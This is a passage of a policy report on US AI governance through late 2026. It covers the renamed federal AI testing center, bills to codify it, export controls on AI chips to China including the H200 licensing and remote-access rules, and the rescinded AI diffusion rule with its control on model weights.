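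The center's mission statement barely changed when it was renamed. In November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable edit replaced references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff".

The arrangements around the office were changing more. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as well as Vice President Vance and Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It will make recommendations on subjects such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. After 120 days, the White House may extend the Force's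 work or move it elsewhere. Much of this work overlaps with what CAISSI studies, but the Force is a temporary committee of senior officials and does not replace a testing laboratory.

Eight days later Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office. Lutnick had invited the two men to manage CAISSI jointly with him about six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which carried the Reuters story. If so, the White House was already helping to run CAISSI in the spring, around the time of Burns's removal.

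By 8 November the arrangement had apparently begun, at least informally. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

### Money and staff beside the British institute

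Reports of the office's budget differ, mainly because they count different money.

| Date | US office | UK institute by comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $10 million initial budget | Not given | EA Crux Project |
| July 2026 | About $15 million for the year | Almost six times the funding, more than three times the staff | Transformer |
| November 2026 | $10 million a year | About eight times the funding | Associated Press |

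The July figure counts the $10 million that Congress had appropriated plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The November figure leaves the loan out. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, so they differ much less than "six times" and "eight times" suggest. Without the loan, the American office has as much money as it had in 2024, although the companies it works with have grown much larger.

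The British institute cannot regulate companies either. Its advantage is its resources and its standing inside government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its research informs regulation. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its advantage doesn't come from having a permanent head, since in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director.

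### Capture or influence

Some critics think that moving CAISI's staff closer to the White House will damage its independence. They told the Associated Press that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

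Others think the office could gain prominence, and perhaps money. The White House official who spoke to The Information said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decision-makers. Doing so would be a reasonable response to the events of the summer, when the office had the expertise but the president was listening to others. Leung's position in Britain also shows that an institute can be close to the head of government and still have companies include its findings in their safety documents.

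There is little evidence that industry captured the office. OpenAI called for strengthening it in a June policy blueprint, although the company might prefer a tester whose findings do not bind it. The officials who halted the office's publications wanted security to count for more, while Sacks disagreed and warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. The evidence better supports Toh's criticism. The office stopped publishing most of its assessments on the orders of security officials, and from the explanations given so far, its first director of 2026 lost his job because of his former employer.

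Some loss of openness would be worthwhile if the office's results began to affect decisions, but there is little sign of that so far. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, and CAISI has a role in it. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). As of the Associated Press report in November, the office had neither a permanent director nor a larger regular budget.

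The office therefore counts as weakened in December 2026. It still tests models and has agreements with more companies than a year earlier, but the public learns less about its results and it has less control over its own work. Some of that work may also be moving elsewhere in NIST, which in July launched a separate programme that grades AI models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

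### Bills to write the office into law

In February 2026 two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the office a statutory basis. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The Great American AI Act, a much larger House draft, would authorise $100 million a year for the office, more than the British institute now receives.

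The bill that has moved furthest, Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, is narrower. It passed the House Science Committee on 25 June, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would write the office's existing tasks into law and authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Members wanted to authorise more, but House rules keep a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the office out of NIST and whether it needs more powers.

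Obernolte argues for the bill on grounds of continuity, saying it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create a new agency. Kratsios agreed in January that Congress should codify the office, but wanted it to concentrate on standards, a much narrower role than its supporters want. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that with the extra money the office could do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better".

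If Congress passed the bill, a future Commerce Secretary could not abolish the office or rewrite its tasks with a press release. Companies would still decide whether to submit their models, and neither they nor federal agencies would have to act on the results. A statutory list of tasks would not by itself stop a president from dismissing the director, or stop the president's aides from delaying a report. Preventing these actions would require specific provisions, such as a requirement to publish reports.

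As of 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that had passed the Science Committee had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said that they could be combined for a vote in December. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

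## Controls on selling AI chips to China

Export controls are mandatory for AI companies, unlike model testing by the US institute. Selling a listed chip to a Chinese customer without a licence is a federal crime. The controls on AI chips date from October 2022 and rest on a 2018 statute, so they did not depend on Order 14110. The Trump administration changed them separately. It let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China some chips that Biden's rules had blocked, and in November 2026 it restricted the renting of chips abroad.

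### How an export control works

Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) on 13 August 2018, as part of that year's defence law. It lets the executive list sensitive goods, software and technology. Exporting a listed item, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another or transferring it within a country may then require a licence.

BIS runs this system. An exporter first finds the product's code on the Commerce Control List, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for servers that contain them. The exporter then checks whether that code requires a licence for the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which face the tightest rules. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments before it decides.

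Whether BIS grants a license depends heavily on the review standard. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses all but exceptional applications, so few companies apply. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review standard, without changing the list.

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but they are still subject to US export controls under BIS's foreign direct product rules, which cover items made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, without issuing a public rule.

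ECRA says little about which chips the executive must control, so an administration can loosen the controls as quickly as it can tighten them.

### The rules of 2022 to 2024

BIS put advanced AI chips on its export control list in October 2022. At first a chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that exchanged data more slowly.

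In October 2023 BIS stopped testing chips for link speed and judged them mainly on computing power. It also required licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS described the 2023 rules as reinforcing the 2022 controls, which aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

The measure of computing power is total processing performance, or TPP:

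**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula multiplies by 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. A chip can usually handle about twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives a similar score for both sizes, and BIS uses the highest score.

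Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China after the October 2023 rules, performs about 148 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8, or 2,368. The table shows the TPP of three stronger chips, calculated the same way from the makers' published speeds. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200.

| Chip | MacTOPS at 8 bits | TPP | At or above the main licensing threshold (4,800)? | Below the January 2026 line (21,000)? | Memory bandwidth |
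|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | No | Yes | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Yes | Yes | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 1,307 | about 20,900 | Yes | Yes, barely | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | Yes | No | 8,000 GB/s |

A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China. Lower thresholds apply to chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area, and one of them starts at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia built the H20 to have a TPP of 2,368, just below that threshold.

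In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to the parts and machines China would need to make its own chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised control list entries, covering chip-making equipment, related software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside an AI processor. BIS also added two foreign direct product rules. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build a domestic chip industry.

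A month later, in the last week of Biden's term, BIS turned to Chinese companies that design chips and pay foreign factories to make them. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories to check such customers more closely and to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless the factories could show otherwise.

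### The H20 and the H200, 2025

The Trump administration first tightened the controls. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that H20 sales to China would need a licence. The H20's total processing performance (TPP) was too low to trigger the published rule, so the government imposed the requirement by letter, which also covered chips matching the H20's memory or link speed. Running a trained model requires reading its weights repeatedly, so memory speed matters, and the H20's was close to the H200's. Nvidia warned investors that it might have to write off up to $5.5 billion in unsold chips and purchase commitments.

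By mid-July the administration had changed its mind and said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China.

The payment raised a legal question because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* noted that Congress might examine whether the government had authority to take the money. Some former officials had also objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, because the United States had previously refused to negotiate with China on those terms.

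On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, and BIS had refused to license chips of its class under the Biden rules. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported the administration's argument that the chips being sold were generations behind the newest technology. In December 2025 the H200 was one generation behind Blackwell, and the next generation, Vera Rubin, was due in 2026. The H200's TPP is 44% of the B200's, so about 2.3 H200s could match one B200 on paper, though they would need more electricity and networking.

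The controls were therefore weakened in December 2025, although the published rules had barely changed. Blackwell chips remained off limits.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added the H200 decision to the regulations. It moved applications to export some chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These chips still need a licence, and BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

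To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, have a TPP below 21,000 and have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both limits are just above the specifications of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as examples, and well below those of the B200. The bandwidth limit prevents makers from combining a low TPP with much faster memory, which the H20 had shown was possible. Applicants must also meet conditions on supply, volume, testing and customers.

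The exporter must certify, with data, that the sale will not delay any order from an American customer. It must also show that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips meant for users in the United States.

**Volume.** Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts by aggregate total processing performance (TPP), from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application.

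Suppose Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers. Each has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so their combined TPP would be about 15.8 billion. The cap on shipments to China would be half of that, about 7.9 billion, or 500,000 chips. If Nvidia had already sent 400,000 to China, it could send 100,000 more. If American customers then bought another 200,000, the cap would rise to 600,000, and Nvidia could send 200,000 more instead of 100,000.

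The cap on each chip depends on that chip's total US sales to date. Blackwell sales in the United States don't raise the H200's cap, so that cap will almost stop growing once American buyers have moved to newer chips. The rule therefore allows the largest sales of chips that were once popular with American customers, and these chips fall further behind newer ones over time.

Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory headquartered there must test all or a sample of it. The laboratory may have no financial stake in any party to the deal. The testing requirement also helps the government collect its share of the sale, because chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States to be tested, and on 14 January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on imported chips of this class. Collecting the share as an import duty avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

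**Customers.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, describe the buyer's security and obtain the buyer's procedures for screening customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list any remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer needs BIS approval to share model weights trained on the chips with users it has not disclosed.

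These last conditions are the hardest to enforce. Testing a chip in a US laboratory cannot show who will be using it a year later in a Chinese data centre. To find that out, BIS relies mainly on information that the exporter gets from the buyer, although it says it will routinely check parts of the certifications.

Chinese buyers may also have influenced the conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reported a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and Teter presented their position to officials. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of their changes.

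### Many licences, few chips

Licence records are normally confidential, but ECRA lets certain committee chairmen disclose them. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did so on 19 November 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026), about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send between December 2025 and May 2026.

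Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reported that Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. However, the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Bloomberg Law reporting relayed by Inquisitr.

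The approvals show how many chips the administration was willing to let companies sell to China. If all the chips had been H200s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would have equalled that of about 387,000 B200s. Under the 50% cap, Nvidia would have needed to ship about 1.76 million H200s to American customers first. The records combine Nvidia and AMD chips, which have separate caps, so the real figures differ.

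Very few of these chips reached China under the licences. The committee's records, which Lau and colleagues dated to 11 May, marked the orders "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few" (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). Nvidia told Reuters that it had received some licences but, by November, no longer shipped H200s to China (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). In the three months to October it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region.

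Chips also reach China without licences. Gregory Allen, who founded the analysis firm Decision Tree Research and once worked on AI weapons at the Defense Department, told NPR that billions of dollars' worth of chips had arrived this way, some of them at military AI research organisations (*Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, 2026). Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close ties to the army had bought H200s the month before, even though it was on a US export blacklist. Licence records cannot be used to count such purchases.

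### The argument over selling

Supporters of sales want to keep Chinese developers on American technology. They argue that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will have a protected home market where they can improve their products and eventually compete abroad. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article that largely favors tighter rules, calls this the strongest argument against them. The government also collects revenue from the sales, and the January rule gives American customers priority.

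Opponents reply that computing power is the resource China most lacks. American restrictions on chip-making equipment have limited what Chinese factories can produce, so each imported chip adds to a supply that China cannot easily expand alone. Allen told NPR that both governments see the technology as foundational to future military superiority. At a House hearing in January 2026, the expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI production but warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

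The evidence is mixed on whether China would stay dependent on American chips if Nvidia could sell to it. Requests for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest that Chinese companies still prefer American chips to the domestic ones they can get. But the Congressional Research Service points out that China's government already seeks self-reliance in technology and limits foreign companies' access to its market. Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, soon after Washington had allowed them again. If Beijing means to build its own chip industry either way, sales give China computing power now without giving the United States much lasting influence.

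Almost no licensed H200 chips have arrived in China since the US decided to allow their sale, so there is little evidence that the sales strengthened China's army or slowed Huawei.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still use AI chips they could not buy by renting time on them in foreign data centres. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly say whether that covered foreign data centres that kept the chips and rented them out. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

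BIS closed this gap with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies or companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It also formally repealed the AI diffusion rule, Biden's attempt to limit chip exports worldwide.

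The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of the chips involved. That is about 758 H200s (15,832 TPP each) or 333 B200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked sites working as one are counted together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting the work across connected buildings.

The rule also applies after delivery. A data centre that lawfully bought chips to serve European customers needs a licence before it starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese customer. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Systems that online shops, social media companies and others use only to recommend products or posts are exempt if the exporter reports them.

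BIS reviews applications for rental licences case by case. On paper, that is a lighter standard than the presumption of denial that still applies to selling a Blackwell chip directly to a Chinese company. The practical difference will depend on how many rental licences BIS grants.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip.

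The effects came quickly. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips. Under the old rules, a Chinese company could still rent computing power on that scale.

#### Doubts about the legal basis

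The legal basis for the rental controls is weaker than for the older chip controls. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this power but never passed Congress. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether ECRA authorises the whole rule.

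BIS calls the new control an extension of existing ones. It also claims that part of the ban is not new, because a licence was already required when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that broke that rule should report themselves. Some of them probably believed they were complying, since BIS had not clearly stated the rule before.

The administration seems to have been divided. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency's own regulation. WilmerHale took it as a sign of disagreement between departments.

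As of December 2026, controls on direct sales of the H200 and similar chips are weaker than they were on 19 January 2025, although few such sales have taken place. The controls on Blackwell chips remain, and those on renting chips are stricter than any that BIS enforced under Biden. "Weakened" is still the best single label overall, because the January 2026 rule remains in force and Nvidia could resume shipments under it without a new decision by Congress.

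### Chip bills in the defence law

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of that year's defence law. Trump then approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The January rule's supply certificate is a version of Banks's idea, but BIS can drop the certificate at any time.

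Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025 in response to the H200 decision. The original bill required the administration to notify Congress before licensing chips at least as capable as the H20 for export to China and other adversaries, and gave lawmakers 30 days to review the sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The bill was modeled on the law on arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026, after adding a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

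The House passed its version of the yearly defence bill on 22 July 2026. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to start debate had failed, 50 to 46, because Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall funding, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The chip bills might have stalled along with the defence bill.

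Events at Nvidia changed the politics of chip controls. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that US authorities had investigated for suspected chip smuggling. American officials reportedly believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denied this, and Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him. According to The Business Times, Huang told lawmakers in closed questioning on 1 December that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them, but he accepted that some had reached China.

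Two days later Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put three chip bills into the final defence text. Eastland, reporting for Bloomberg on 4 December, described them as follows:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
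- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location tracker or inventory monitor for advanced chips sent abroad, to help prevent diversion.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chip-making tools to China. American officials would negotiate with allies first and then apply controls to foreign companies, such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML. Servicing machines already in China would need American permission, after lawmakers dropped an outright ban.

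None of this was law on 4 December 2026. The final text was not yet public, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence law every year for more than half a century, so this one was likely to pass, but the White House could still lobby for changes. Lau and colleagues described the updated AI OVERWATCH Act as a permanent ban, while Eastland reported an 18-month minimum.

Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January 2027, which gave Republican leaders a reason to write their own terms into this year's bill. Industry's position had also shifted. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly unworkable, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use software that can locate the chips.

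Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban's main effect would be to stop him or a later president from changing course. The bill's language on renting would also give the November rule firmer legal support. A ban limited to Blackwell-class chips would leave H200 licences with BIS, subject to any review power the final text gives Congress.

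## The AI diffusion rule and the control on model weights

In the Biden administration's last week, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 (volume 90, page 4544). Exporters already needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China and other restricted countries, and the rule would have extended this requirement to every country. It would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, which no earlier rule had controlled.

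Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

### Three groups of countries

The rule's operative text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, treats countries in three ways.

The first group was the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies located and headquartered in these places could buy chips under an exception to the licence requirement. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described this as "no restrictions", which was nearly true, though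 buyers still had to sign a promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

At the other end were China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for them.

Every other country was in the middle tier, including Poland, Israel, Switzerland, India and Singapore. BIS would presume approval for licence applications from these countries until the chips it had licensed for a country reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, a cap that covered 2025 to 2027. After that, it would refuse further applications. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

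Nvidia's H100, the chip that preceded the H200, shows how large the cap was. The two chips have the same peak speed, so the H100 also has a TPP of 15,832:

**790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s**

This matches the White House's figure of 50,000 advanced chips per country. A country that bought Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, would have reached the cap after about 22,000 chips.

BIS later approved far more for China. If the 879,868 chips in the licences that Representative Mast disclosed in November 2026 were all H200s, their combined TPP was almost 18 times the three-year cap for a middle-group country. Few of those chips shipped, but the approvals show how much Washington's view of acceptable sales had changed.

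### Buying chips outside the cap

A country's cap was not a limit on all the chips it could receive. BIS created several routes that did not count towards it.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s | Counts towards the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | Yes |
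| Ordinary licences, with the cap doubled | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | Yes |
| National authorisation, per company per country, by 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,900 | No |

The small-order exception was meant for universities, hospitals and research organisations. The White House described it as applying to each order, but the rule's limit covers everything a buyer and its parent company receive from all suppliers in a calendar year.

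Larger buyers could apply for authorisation as trusted data centre operators, which the rule calls validated end users. A national authorisation let a company from any country outside the embargoed group build data centres in one named country. A universal authorisation let companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies build in many countries without a licence for each shipment.

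Companies with a universal authorisation could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

Suppose an American cloud company owned chips equivalent to one million H100s. At least 500,000 would have to stay in the United States. The company could put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as India. To use the full 250,000, it would need data centres in at least four of those countries.

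Both authorisations had demanding security conditions. Operators had to meet the US government's standards for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, keep server rooms windowless, and have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They also had to remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. National applicants had to list their customers and show that they could check whether chips had left the country, for example by timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers.

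These routes weaken the claim that the rule restricted friendly countries to 50,000 chips each. A middle-group country with one trusted national company could have received more than seven times that number, not counting chips for American cloud companies. But the United States would have decided which companies qualified, and it could have withdrawn an authorisation if a company broke the conditions.

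### The control on model weights

BIS gave model weights their own code on the Commerce Control List, 4E091. It covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, above a certain amount of training compute. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports the threshold as more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would need a licence to send those weights to any country.

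The control exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the most capable open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, although it was above the basic threshold. BIS would therefore stop controlling older closed models as open ones improved, which made sense because a buyer could download an open model that was just as capable.

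Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could store controlled weights in most other countries if the site met the rule's security requirements. BIS would presumptively deny license applications from companies based anywhere else. If a foreign developer trained a sufficiently large closed model on chips covered by US rules, the model's weights and those of any fine-tuned version would also be subject to US export law.

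Cloud companies had a further duty when a customer from outside the first group rented computers to train a controlled model. According to AGORA's text, the provider had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, then either apply for any licence the export required or tell the customer to do so.

The control covered possession of the weights, not use of a model over the internet. Someone who sends questions to a model on its developer's servers receives the answers but not the weights. BIS did not prohibit trusted data centre operators from offering such access, and said it would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

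### Why limit friendly countries?

One of the Biden administration's two main reasons for including friendly countries in the rule was to prevent diversion, because a chip exported to a third country can be resold or rented to a Chinese company. The White House said the rule would thwart smuggling and close loopholes in the earlier controls.

The second was to influence where companies would train the most capable models. The White House wanted the world's AI to run on American technology without moving that technology offshore. In the BIS announcement, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries. Restrictions on China alone could not do that, because American cloud companies might still have built their largest data centres wherever land, power and permits were easiest to get.

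In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas (2025) called the rule possibly "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". He contrasted it with the earlier policy, which had targeted China and a few other countries. Under the new rule, BIS would decide how many chips most countries could import, where companies could install them and how they had to protect them.

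Industry objected strongly to the rule. Nvidia called it misguided and argued that it would give officials control over how American companies design and sell their products worldwide. Oracle, which rents out computing power, warned that it would hand much of the global market to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft objected mainly to the numerical limits on middle-group countries and less to the security standards, which large cloud companies could meet more easily than small ones.

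Governments objected to the grouping itself. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group, although the EU is a single market where companies move equipment freely between countries. The European Commission complained about the different treatment and said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and the Baltic states were American military allies but had the same status as countries with no such alliance.

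The main disagreement was over how a capped country would respond. If it bought fewer chips, or accepted American security conditions to get more, the rule would work as intended. If it turned to Chinese suppliers, American companies would lose sales and Washington would lose influence. The rule never operated, so neither prediction was tested. But Chinese chip production was limited, a point also central to the earlier debate over H200 sales, so a quick switch to Chinese suppliers would probably have been difficult in 2025.

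### Rescission by press release

On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. It called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", told its enforcement staff not to enforce them, and promised a replacement later.

According to the web version of the press release, Commerce had "announced" a rescission of the diffusion rule, but according to the PDF, dated a day earlier, it had "initiated" one. "Initiated" was more accurate because BIS had not issued a new rule to repeal the old one. The diffusion rule therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force.

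On paper, an American company still needed a licence to send a large shipment of H100s to Poland, but BIS acted as though that requirement had ended. According to Morrison Foerster, it was also unclear whether parts of the rule that merely restated older BIS guidance were still valid. An article in National Law Review compared the department's handling of the rule to throwing out a struggling but working toaster before buying a new one.

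### The Government Accountability Office's decision

On 19 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to the GAO's head before it takes effect. Congress then has a period to overturn the rule through a faster procedure.

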